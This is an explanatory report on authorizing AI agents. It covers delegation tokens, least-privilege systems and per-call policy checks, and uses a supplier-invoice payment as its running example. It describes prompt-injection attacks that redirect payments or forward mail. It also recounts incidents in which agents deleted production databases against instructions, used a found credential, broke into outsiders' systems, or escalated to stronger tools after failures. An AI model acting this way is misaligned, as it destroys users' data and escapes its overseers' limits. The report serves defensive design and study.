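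| Complete, tamper-evident log | Each payment has a record of who passed on the authority | Partial or none |
| Decisions made outside the model | Software other than the model allows or refuses the payment | Partial |

"Partial or none" marks the three requirements on which Dantuluri and Sundi contradict themselves. One of their tables gives MCP partial credit for replacing keys and for revocation but none for logging, and another gives it partial credit only for logging.

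Three widely used toolkits for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, met none of the eight requirements by default. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, and the agent's out-of-scope tool calls went through. For CrewAI and AutoGen, they inspected the code that runs tools. None of the three claims to be an authorization system, and a developer could still build something safe by adding the missing checks separately. Dantuluri and Sundi also cite an independent audit that reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph and two other toolkits.

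They then built a broker, a program that stands between agents and tools. At each handover it issues a narrower, short-lived token tied to the recipient, and it checks every tool call against the token. They simulated 2,000 random handovers in an environment with 8,100 possible actions and assumed that an attacker had taken over the sub-agent. The sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions when the main agent passed on its own broad token, compared with an average of 1.5 when the broker was used.

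The contrast is large mostly because Dantuluri and Sundi compared a token that covers everything with one that covers a single small task. A bigger environment would have widened the gap, and they say the size of the reduction isn't the point. They care more that the sub-agent's reach stays the same as the environment grows. The test does show that their broker follows its own rules. The broker also accepted none of 200,000 forged or altered tokens and withstood 11 direct attacks on its design.

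There are other reasons for caution. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they haven't released the broker's code. They used a synthetic environment with no language model. They also assume that the identity provider, token service and enforcement software work correctly and that attackers can't break into them. When they let an attacker present the victim's machine identity, the stolen token worked.

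The paper reports that the broker blocks the confused deputy, but it can do so only when the misuse falls outside the grant. If the sub-agent is permitted only to pay Norland's invoice, and the grant leaves the account number open, the broker will let it pay the account number in the March email. Keeping the average number of reachable actions to 1.5 does not prevent the wrong payment if that payment is one of them.

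### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The token rules in the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification explain why Dantuluri and Sundi give it partial credit. When an agent's software asks for a token, it must state which server the token is for, and that server must check that the token was issued for it. The specification also forbids token passthrough, in which a server forwards a token it received to another service. If both servers follow these rules, a ledger server that receives the invoice agent's token can't use it to call the payment server.

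These rules restrict a token to one server, but they don't narrow what it allows there. If the agent gives its payment token to a sub-agent, the payment server will accept the sub-agent's request because the token is meant for that server. The developer has to add attenuation separately, through token exchange or something like macaroons.

The same revision of the Model Context Protocol deprecates dynamic client registration, the source of the anonymous clients that worried South, though servers may keep it for compatibility. In the preferred replacement, a program publishes its details at a web address and uses that address as its identifier, so a server can at least see which domain the program comes from. This revision was still current in September, according to WorkOS (2026), which sells login software.

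Many servers fall well short of the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools with no authentication. The researchers tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one.

### When the other agent belongs to another company

The manufacturer can make most of this work internally because it chooses the authorization server and decides what the scopes mean. Suppose, though, that its agent tries to settle the bank account question by asking Norland's agent, which presents a token from Norland's own authorization server. The manufacturer's software has to determine whether to trust that server, which name in the token belongs to a person, and whether that person may speak for Norland about bank details. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes that even an ordinary MCP connection can involve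 several systems and cross company boundaries.

According to *AI Identity*, no widely deployed token format contains a delegation chain that an outsider can verify cryptographically. Specifications also differ on what services should do with a chain. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension, would require services to validate every link and check that no link adds permissions, whereas RFC 8693 excludes earlier actors from access decisions.

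Several people have submitted drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth and its extensions. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes that several kinds of token describe an agent and the user it acts for in the same way. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for preserving and checking the whole chain. It defines six versions, some of which disclose only part of the chain, which might suit a company that doesn't want to show its suppliers how its internal agents are organized. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) would let a program look up which details a service expects in a request such as the Norland payment, which the two sides currently have to agree on privately.

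All three are individual drafts, which anyone can submit, and none is a standard. McGuinness's April version was due to expire on 1 November, and the draft by Prasad and colleagues expires on 17 December. Authors often replace such drafts with new versions.

Payments between strangers may get a separate system. South describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a shopper signs an "intent mandate" that records the instruction, then a "cart mandate" that approves a particular purchase. For tasks the shopper has authorised in advance, the agent can produce the cart mandate itself if the purchase exactly meets the conditions in the intent mandate. This permission is closer to approval of a single payment than to a scope such as `payments`, and the seller gets signed evidence of what the buyer wanted. The protocol helps the manufacturer less, because it already knows that it wants to pay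 Norland and needs to find out from Norland where to send the money.

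## Limiting permissions to the task at hand

A delegation can name the right people and carry valid signatures but still permit far more than the task requires. In several incidents in 2025 and 2026, agents did damage with access they did not need for their tasks.

### Agents that could reach too much

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software company leaders, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. According to his posts at the time, he had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent then deleted the app's live database. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied that this was unacceptable and should never have been possible. The agent was doing development work but could write to the live database, and the freeze was only a chat message, like Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw. Replit began giving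 apps separate databases for development and production, which would have kept the live data out of the agent's reach.

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, described a similar loss in April 2026. An agent in the code editor Cursor was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. Crane wrote that the agent had standing instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone asked for them. He also wrote that the token was for managing web domains, and that he hadn't known it could delete volumes. The agent could not have deleted the volume with a token limited to domains.

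Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given them a real internet connection. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judges the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real. A network that reached only the test machines would have kept the models out of outsiders' systems, whatever they believed.

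### What the clerk, the agent and the task each allow

Let $U$ be the set of actions the user may take, $A$ the set the company would ever let this agent take, and $T$ the set this task needs. The agent's effective permission should be

$$P = U \cap A \cap T$$

so an action goes ahead only if it is in all three sets.

Suppose the clerk may order payments of up to €20,000 to accounts in the approved supplier records and correct small errors in the ledger. The company lets the invoice agent pay the same accounts, up to €50,000, but never lets it edit the ledger or the supplier records. The task is to pay the invoices due this week.

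| Action | Clerk | Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Norland's €18,400 to the account in the supplier records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Pay a €23,000 invoice due this week | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Correct a €12 error on an invoice due this week | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Pay an approved supplier a month early | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

The payment tool's key would allow all three payments, since it works for transfers of up to €50,000 to any account. It would also allow a transfer to the account in the March email. The rule blocks that transfer because neither the clerk nor the agent may pay an account outside the supplier records, but it can't detect errors in those records.

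### The case for giving an agent its user's access

A simpler view is that an agent's permissions $P$ should equal its user's permissions $U$. Companies have already decided what each employee may do, and an agent with the same access would rarely get stuck halfway through a job. It also couldn't show employees data they have no right to see.

Limiting an agent to its user's rights would have allowed both database deletions. Lemkin and Crane were entitled to delete their own databases, but neither had asked an agent to do so. The user's rights are a sensible upper limit, but they include many actions the user would never want taken as part of a particular job.

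*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from GitHub. An agent that summarises the open issues in one repository needs two read-only tools. If its user connects it with an older type of token that has the broad `repo` scope, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and it can use them in every repository the user can open.

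Employees also have far more access than they use. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. Companies can tolerate this partly because people mostly ignore access they don't need. An agent that reads text from strangers might use that access, because an injected instruction can lead it to use permissions its user has forgotten about.

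Fixed limits on an agent help, but they don't replace limits set by the task. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent with a spending limit of $500 per transaction. If the user tells it to pay $100, the $500 limit does not entitle it to pay $499.

### Rules about tools and their arguments

The user's rights and the company's limits change slowly, so administrators can write them down in advance. But the set $T$ differs with every request, so someone or something has to work it out each time.

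*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits an agent's permissions with a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as "send Slack messages only to alice", and ordinary software blocks any call that no rule allows. A company can write fixed rules that apply to all tasks. A language model then adds rules for the current request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

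Since the model that proposes these changes reads what the agent's tools return, an attacker may be able to influence it. Shi and colleagues therefore compare each new policy with the old one using an SMT solver, a program that can settle logical questions of this kind. If $\mathcal{C}(\pi)$ is the set of tool calls that a policy $\pi$ allows, a new policy $\pi'$ takes effect automatically only when

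$$\mathcal{C}(\pi') \subseteq \mathcal{C}(\pi)$$

and anything broader needs approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile text could lead Progent to relax its own limits, and that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand. Progent's approval step deals with the first objection as long as whoever approves the changes is careful.

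On AgentDojo, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% with little change in how many ordinary tasks the agent completed. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and to zero with rules written by people with extra care. The agent used GPT-4o, an old model. The main tests assumed a careless user who approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, so the low attack rates don't depend on good human judgment. Only 6% of the policy changes on AgentDojo were expansions.

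The subset test treats every narrower policy as safe, which could go wrong for the Norland invoice. Suppose the first policy lets the agent pay the invoice to any account. The policy model then reads the March email and proposes allowing payment only to the account given in that email. Because the new policy is narrower, it takes effect without approval, and the agent can then pay only the wrong account. A fixed rule that restricts payments to accounts in the approved supplier records would prevent this.

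### Policies written without reading the mail

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system that keeps untrusted text away from the model that writes the policy. Conseca gives this model the user's request, descriptions of the tools, and context the developer trusts, such as the date and a list of email addresses. The model writes limits for each tool, with a human-readable reason, and ordinary software enforces the limits.

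In one example, Alice asks an agent to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The policy for this task lets the agent send mail from Alice's address to addresses at her company if the subject contains "urgent". It doesn't let the agent delete anything, because the request doesn't require deleting anything.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks, running each five times with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It did about as well, at 12.2, under a fixed policy that banned only deletion. It completed none under a policy that banned every change, because all the tasks required writing something. The agent completed fewer tasks with Conseca than with no policy partly because some of Conseca's policies refused harmless steps, such as creating an empty file before filling it.

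The security test used one planted email, in which an employee asked for all messages about urgent security problems to be forwarded to the employee's address. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca allowed forwarding for only one task, in which the user had asked the agent to do whatever the urgent emails requested. That is a reasonable result, but a single email is weak evidence of how well Conseca would resist a determined attacker.

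### The smallest set of scopes

A person who connects an agent to Gmail or Google Calendar usually has to choose from the OAuth scopes that the service offers. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, work out which of these scopes a task needs. The agent submits its plan as a list of tool calls, and MiniScope looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers them all:

$$\text{minimise} \quad \sum_{v} \text{cost}(v)\, x_v$$

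where $x_v$ is 1 if the set includes scope $v$ and 0 if it doesn't. The cost of a scope is based on the number of operations it allows. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the smallest total, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

MiniScope then asks the user to grant any scopes the agent doesn't already have. The user can grant them once, for the session, or permanently. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and adds them only to calls that the granted scopes cover.

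When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the scopes in place of MiniScope, commercial models found the smallest set 70% to 83% of the time and open models 20% to 34%. MiniScope added a delay of only a few percent. These tests measured how well MiniScope chose scopes, not how many attacks it stopped. It is designed not to interfere with a task once the user has granted the scopes in the plan. But in a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it had to ask for confirmation in 18% to 60% of cases, depending on the type of user.

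The minimal set of permissions may not be the only reasonable choice. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether the minimal set is unique. For example, one permission might let the invoice agent read all of Norland's invoices, and another might let it read all invoices from June. Either would let it read the invoice due this week, but neither covers everything the other does, and which is less risky depends on what else those invoices contain.

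The agent also writes the plan, so a manipulated agent can request more permissions than the task needs. Zhu and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the agent to delete it after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and the user sees an unexpected request for full access to Gmail. If the user refuses, the email isn't deleted, but the reply isn't sent either. MiniScope does not protect against misuse within a granted scope, such as a payment to the wrong account.

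### Permission from the request itself

Intent-based permissions come from what the user has asked for. Sharma and colleagues take this idea furthest in PAuth, a system that treats a specific request as permission for exactly the operations needed to carry it out. They compare it to a house purchase, where the buyer signs one contract and an escrow company then makes the payments the contract calls for. The lender and the inspector don't each have to ask the buyer whether the company may deal with them, and the company can't take more money from the buyer's account a month later.

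Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of the balance on a Citi account from a Chase account. PAuth works as follows:

1. The user's software sends the request to both banks' servers.
2. Each server uses a language model to translate the request into a short program, and ordinary software extracts from it the calls that the server should expect.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 in a signed "envelope", which records the value and the call that produced it.
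4. The agent asks Chase to pay Citi $100 and attaches the envelope.
5. Chase checks Citi's signature, divides 400 by 4 and accepts the payment. If the agent had asked for $101, or named a different recipient, Chase would have asked the user first.

An OAuth scope can't express "a quarter of the balance", because nobody knows the amount when the user grants the scope. PAuth also avoids asking the user to approve each step. Of the 100 tasks that Sharma and colleagues tested, 44 needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five.

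The researchers based most of the tasks on AgentDojo and made 634 calls that departed from them, such as by changing an amount or a recipient or using a tool the task didn't need. PAuth stopped all 634 and prompted the user each time, so the result depends on the user giving the right answer. It let 71 of the 100 tasks run without interruption as first worded, and all 100 after the researchers rewrote the vague ones. The altered calls tested the software that compares calls with the request, but not whether an attacker could corrupt the request or its translation.

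Sharma and colleagues assume that the user reviews every request carefully and that the servers' models translate it correctly. They argue that a mistranslation would usually block a legitimate call, since it would let a bad one through only if it happened to match an attacker's account and amount. This is convincing for random errors, but less convincing when the user has pasted someone else's message into the request, a risk that Zhu and colleagues point out. The system could then grant what the stranger wanted.

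Another weakness is that people often have no intention about the detail that matters. The clerk wants to pay Norland's invoice but has probably never thought about the account number, so a server has to supply it. If the number comes from the supplier records, PAuth can restrict the agent to that account. If it comes from the mailbox, the mail server's signed envelope can accurately report the number from the March email, and the payment will match the request. Intent is a good way to work out $T$, but it can't replace the other two limits.

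### Narrowing the tools at each step

The tools a task requires also change as it proceeds. An agent reading invoices doesn't yet need a payment tool, and it is most likely to read something hostile at that stage. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) lists AgenTRIM among the existing ways to enforce least privilege outside the model. Before the agent starts work, AgenTRIM checks the tools' code and records of their use to establish what they do. While the agent is working, it limits which tools are available at each step and checks each call. In tests on AgentDojo, AgenTRIM substantially reduced successful attacks while the agent still completed most of its tasks.

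Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, describe a filter that hides a risky tool until the agent needs it for the next step towards its goal and a trusted source has supplied the required authorisation. For the invoice agent, the payment tool might stay hidden until the supplier-records service had set a value called `account_confirmed`. In tests with seven models, the filter prevented injected text from triggering the risky tools it targeted, and the agents could still finish properly authorised tasks.

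The protection failed when Iyer and Babu let injected text set the authorising value. If reading an email containing the words "our new account has been confirmed" is enough to set `account_confirmed`, the sender controls when the payment tool appears. Even when a genuine confirmation makes the tool available, the agent can still enter the wrong amount.

### Tasks that nobody can specify in advance

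All these systems have trouble with requests such as "do what my manager's email asks". If the policy model doesn't read the email, it can't determine which permissions the task needs, but if it does, it may grant whatever the email asks for, even if someone other than the manager wrote it. Conseca accepts the first problem, and Progent tries to manage the second by requesting approval. PAuth prompts the user whenever the request leaves out a necessary detail, which is why it interrupted 29 of the 100 original tasks.

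The right balance depends on how varied the work is. The accounts office pays invoices every week in much the same way, so it can keep one rule for months. The rule lets the agent pay only invoices that are approved and due, and only to accounts in the supplier records. A person will sometimes have to handle an unusual invoice, but that seems a minor inconvenience. A personal assistant that books travel in the morning and fixes a website in the afternoon has no such routine, so it will need either inferred permissions or frequent questions.

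How tightly to limit permissions also depends on how much harm a mistake can do, which most of these tests don't measure. They count successful attacks, so an unwanted calendar entry counts as much as a wiped database. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* proposes a score based on how sensitive the affected data is, how far the effects spread and how hard they are to undo. In its pilot of 80 scenarios, attacks succeeded against two agents at the same 20% rate, but one agent did 89 times as much damage by this score. The paper's own system, BlastGuard, works out permissions from the user's trusted request and kept 87.5% of the agents' usefulness on harmless tasks. When guessing what the invoice agent needs, it makes sense to be generous about which documents it may read and strict about which accounts it may pay.

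### Agents that choose a stronger tool than they need

If nobody limits an agent's permissions to what the task needs, the agent decides how much of them to use. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents make that choice. Each of its 544 scenarios has six tools that can do the job, three of them with more privilege than necessary. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager, and can either use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database and skip the checks. The first attempt with each lower-privilege tool fails with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance.

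Six of the 11 models used a stronger tool before they tried all the weaker ones in more than 30% of cases. The rates ranged from under 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Failures made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 started with a stronger tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one weaker tool and in 35 after trying two. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database also looked for another credential after something failed.

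Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce their use of unnecessary privilege. It made one small Qwen model much less likely to do harm, but the model's rate of unnecessary privilege use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privilege use worked better and cut Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%. These models are well behind current ones, so the exact rates are probably out of date, but the spread between models is a good reason not to leave the choice of privilege to the model.

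Parkinson and colleagues tested whether agents choose better when they know how powerful each tool is. They ran the same scenarios on eight models, adding a note to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 8/10". On a large Qwen model, the early use of stronger tools fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. But the share of tasks it completed without any stronger tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%, because it now tried each weaker tool once and then moved to a stronger one, even though every weaker tool would have worked on a second try. Combining the notes with an instruction to use the least privilege and retry first raised the share to 51.1%.

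Caution can also leave tasks unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never chose a stronger tool, but without the extra instruction it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each weaker tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. For a payment, the accounts office would probably want this.

### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose an approach they call elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can request others for a limited time, within a wider "envelope" that its owner sets in advance. Extra permissions use up increasing amounts of a budget that refills slowly. The agent can see these amounts, so it can choose a way to do the job that uses less of the budget, or give back a permission it has finished with. Software outside the model issues the credentials and enforces the budget.

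The price depends partly on power. They suggest a weight of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. It also rises as the agent approaches a combination of permissions that the organisation has forbidden. If the agent already has a fraction $\phi$ of such a combination, the price is multiplied by

$$s = \frac{1}{1 - \phi}$$

One forbidden combination is reading untrusted text, accessing sensitive data, and changing things or sending data out in the same session. The price multiplier is 1.5 when an agent has one of these three permissions and 3 when it has two, and the system refuses the third. Repeated requests also raise the price. If an agent keeps needing the same permission, its owner can consider adding it to the baseline.

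This approach is reasonable when a task's needs are unknown, because a wrong first guess only makes the work more expensive. But it is still a proposal, and Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa call its effectiveness an open question. The experiment with labelled tools tested only the visible prices, and its results suggest that many models would delay using a stronger tool rather than avoid it. Much of the limit on stronger tools would therefore have to come from the budget and the forbidden combinations.

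Forbidding this combination would change how the accounts office pays Norland. The mailbox contains untrusted text, the ledger is sensitive, and a payment changes things, so the agent couldn't use all three in one session. The office could have one session read the mail and report any change of account to a person, and another pay from the ledger and supplier records without seeing the mail. Under the rule, a session that has read untrusted text stays restricted even after the agent gives up its access to the mailbox. The rule also assumes that the agent's memory is empty when a new session starts, but the invoice agent still has its note from March.

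## Checking each action before it runs

In June the invoice agent reaches the Norland invoice, takes the account number from its March note and writes `pay(account, 18400)`. The company may already have decided that its agent can pay only accounts in the supplier records, but that rule can't stop a payment unless software checks the call against it before the money moves.

### Offering a tool and allowing a call

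The simplest way to restrict an agent is to leave tools off the list that its host program shows the model. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) calls this "capability gating" in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*. A capability here is just a tool on the list, unlike Hardy's unforgeable tickets. A developer usually sets the list once, while setting up the agent. Per-call authorization checks every call the model proposes, to decide whether this principal may make this call, with these values, in this session. An agent that pays suppliers must have a payment tool, so gating can't stop the Norland payment.

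Checking the format of a call doesn't stop it either. A format check would reject an amount that isn't a number, but it would accept the account number in the March email, which is well formed.

With a policy check in place, the payment would go like this:

1. The model writes the call.
2. The host program parses it and adds what the model doesn't supply, such as the agent's identity, the clerk's identity and the task.
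3. A policy decision point, which is software that holds the rules, compares the request with them and answers "allow" or "deny".
4. A policy enforcement point, which controls the route to the tool, forwards the call or blocks it.
5. If the answer was "allow", the host program attaches the bank key and the payment service makes the payment. If it was "deny", the model gets a refusal and can try something else or ask the clerk.

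A payment request must not change between approval and payment. In *The Agent Access Model*, published by Cloudflare, Silverlock has the software freeze the complete request, authorize it and then execute that same version. Otherwise a program could get approval to pay one account and then pay another. DPoP wouldn't catch the swap, because its signature doesn't cover the account number.

### What common frameworks check by default

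Mellafe Zuvic looked for a check of this kind in the public source code of three popular products. LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex are general toolkits for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to Stripe's payment services. All three let a developer limit which tools the model can call. By default, none of them checks the values in a call against a policy and refuses the call if they violate it.

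LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually checks the format of the input, and runs the tool. A developer can attach a function that observes each call, but its return value doesn't block the call. LlamaIndex works in much the same way. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex returns a "not found" message to the model and doesn't raise a security alert. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer list the permitted actions and use a key with restricted permissions, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount, customer or currency the model supplies.

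To show the effect, Mellafe Zuvic built a LangChain agent for an imaginary merchant and used a fixed output in place of a manipulated model's. The output called the payout tool to switch payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain ran the call. A similar demonstration worked with LlamaIndex.

These findings are about defaults, and Mellafe Zuvic doesn't call them vulnerabilities. A developer can add a check to any of the three, and LangChain offers optional middleware for human approval. The audit didn't cover the software on Stripe's own servers, which may check more. Still, a developer who keeps the defaults gets no check on values, which agrees with what Dantuluri and Sundi found when they ran LangGraph.

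Managed cloud platforms do somewhat better. On Amazon's Bedrock Agents, according to Surapani and colleagues, Amazon's ordinary access-control system checks the action and resource for every call. The agent's credential doesn't record which person or task a call is for, though, so the system can check whether the agent may use the payment function but not whether the clerk wanted this payment.

### ScopeGate's five stages

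Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a small program that sits between the model and the tools and puts each call through five stages. No language model is involved in the decision. Suppose the accounts office sets a ceiling of €20,000, the most the clerk may order, and uses the accounts in the supplier records as the approved list.

| Stage | Test | Account from the March email | Account from the supplier records |
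|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the policy cover this tool? | Pass | Pass |
| Authorization | Is every restricted value on its approved list? | **Denied** | Pass |
| Money ceiling | Is the amount a finite number between zero and the limit? | Not reached | Pass |
| Idempotency | Has trusted software supplied a key that identifies this payment? | Not reached | Pass, if the host program supplied one |
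| Default deny | Did the call pass every test without an error? | Not reached | Allowed |

The idempotency key lets a payment service recognise a repeated request, such as one from an agent stuck in a loop. ScopeGate's algorithm only requires a key to be present, so the payment service still has to refuse a second payment with the same key.

The design depends on the model being unable to change the approved list. Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly or in advance. The accounts office therefore can't let the agent edit the supplier records.

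The algorithm also tests each value separately, so it would let the agent pay Norland's €18,400 to another approved supplier, or pay Norland €19,900. To prevent both payments, the policy has to tie the account and the amount to invoice 2231, as a detailed OAuth request can.

In the first of two attempts to get past ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic wrote 48 calls by hand, using tricks such as lookalike letters, invisible characters, misspelled tool names and strange amounts. ScopeGate allowed none of them. An earlier version had failed on the value NaN ("not a number"). Any greater-than comparison with NaN is false, so a rule that refuses amounts greater than the ceiling lets NaN through. The current version requires the amount to be a finite number within the allowed range.

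In the second test, a GLM-5.2 model attacked ScopeGate for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate blocked them all. The other rounds produced nine malformed calls and two harmless ones. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all 10 benign calls.

These tests are small, and ScopeGate's designer ran them. Ten benign calls without a refusal are compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 26%, which would make the agent useless to the accounts office. The zeros for unauthorised calls mostly show that the code does what its author intended, since a program that compares values with a list should reject values that aren't on it.

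Another test closely resembles the Norland case. Two cheap models, GLM-4.5 Air and GPT-4o mini, acted as payment agents and read a message imitating business email compromise, a fraud in which someone poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. Both models attempted the unauthorised payout in 10 of 10 trials, and ScopeGate denied every attempt.

### Checking where a value came from

An approved list suits an office that pays the same suppliers every month, but not a person who asks an agent to pay a plumber for the first time. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a check that instead looks at where a value came from. CaMeL's policies do this too, but AgentCap's check is for an ordinary agent that hasn't planned the whole task in advance. The policy lists protected arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, and the software refuses any value for them that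 appears only in untrusted text. If the user typed the plumber's account number, the payment can go through even if an email also contains it.

On AgentDojo's 949 attacks, AgentCap cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 from 33.23% to zero. It barely changed the share of tasks the agent completed during the attacks, which fell from 75.68% to 75.04%, but lowered task completion by 7.2 percentage points when there was no attack. For GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 45.63% to 5.09%. Some of the attacks that still succeeded were meant only to produce a misleading text answer, so there was no tool call to check. Others used an argument the policy didn't protect or a field it hadn't marked as untrusted.

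Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each test once. They wrote the policies knowing the benchmark's tools and task descriptions, although they froze the policies before testing. A company would have to write its own policies for work less predictable than a benchmark. They also leave tracking values through an agent's long-term memory to future work, which is a gap for the Norland payment because the account number comes from that memory.

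### In the application, in a gateway or at the service

The accounts office could put its check in the application that runs the agent, in a gateway that all its agents use to reach their tools, or at the payment service. Surapani and colleagues compare six positions, including these three, and find a consistent trade-off. Moving a check away from the model and closer to the resource gives it more control over what finally happens but less information about the task.

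| Position | Information available | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The clerk's request, earlier steps and, if the software tracks it, the source of each value | A sub-agent or another program calls the payment service directly |
| Gateway | The tool, the values and the token, for every agent connected to it | The token may not identify the task or the person, and some traffic may take another route |
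| Payment service | The payment and the holder of the credential | The payment looks valid, because the service doesn't know why anyone asked for it |

Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with a calendar assistant whose user wants a summary of the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. A check in the application can block the email because the task only involved reading the calendar and the request to send an email came from an invitation. A gateway in front of the email service has only the valid token and the outside recipient to check, so it must either block all outside email or let this one through. But if a sub-agent bypasses the application, only a later check can stop the message.

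For Norland, a gateway would work quite well even without knowing where the account number came from, because it could check the number against the supplier records. The bank doesn't have those records, but it could still enforce a daily limit on every payment, however the request reached it.

Surapani and colleagues and Silverlock both recommend checking actions at more than one point. Silverlock's design checks tool calls in the agent's software and separately restricts which network addresses the agent can reach, so that an error in one check doesn't disable the other. Both checks rely on the same policy, though, and must refuse everything if they lose contact with it.

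Checks must be fast, which limits how much they can consider. Each step in AgentCap took less than 0.2 milliseconds. Surapani and colleagues expect that reasoning about the task, the chain of delegation and the source of each argument could take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, which adds up when an agent makes hundreds of calls.

### Could better judgement replace the check?

Some work is hard to describe with fixed rules. A coding agent may have good reason to delete a thousand files one day and no reason to the next. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask its user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people who approve everything stop paying close attention. In auto mode, a model reviews the agent's actions instead, and this is now the default on several plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the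 default in Claude Code*. The reviewing model tries to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment.

This check runs on every call, but it relies on judgement. The blog gu-log (2026) gives the error rates Anthropic published in March. The system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real calls. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. A programmer with backups might accept those rates, but an accounts office shouldn't accept a check that misses one bad payment in six, although newer models may well do better.

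The case for relying on the agent's own judgement is that the strongest models attempt unauthorised calls much less often than others. Mellafe Zuvic measured how often 27 models attempted an unauthorised call after reading an injected instruction that presented the call as part of the user's task. The mean attempt rate was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for 15 flagship models. Some flagships had rates close to zero, including GLM-5.2 (0.087) and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.000), while GPT-4o mini attempted the call every time. Both groups included models with high rates, and the comparison has no confidence interval.

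An attempt is not a breach. The models in this test had fake tools in a sealed environment, so no money or data went anywhere. In a real system, the attempted call would still have to get past the policy check, the limits on the credential and the service itself. If an attack leads a model to attempt the call with probability $a$, and a fraction $q$ of those calls get through, the chance of a breach is

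$$b = a \times q$$

A flagship model with $a = 0.189$ and no check on its calls ($q = 1$) would let about 19% of such attacks succeed. A cheaper model with $a = 0.603$, behind a check that misses one call in a hundred, would let 0.6% succeed. By this estimate, adding the check prevents more attacks than using the better model, at least for calls that the policy covers.

Low attempt rates also depend on the attack. Mistral Large attempted the call 2.7% of the time when Mellafe Zuvic used a crude instruction, and 45.9% of the time when the same instruction appeared to be part of the task. A model that never attempts the call under one set of attacks may therefore attempt it under another.

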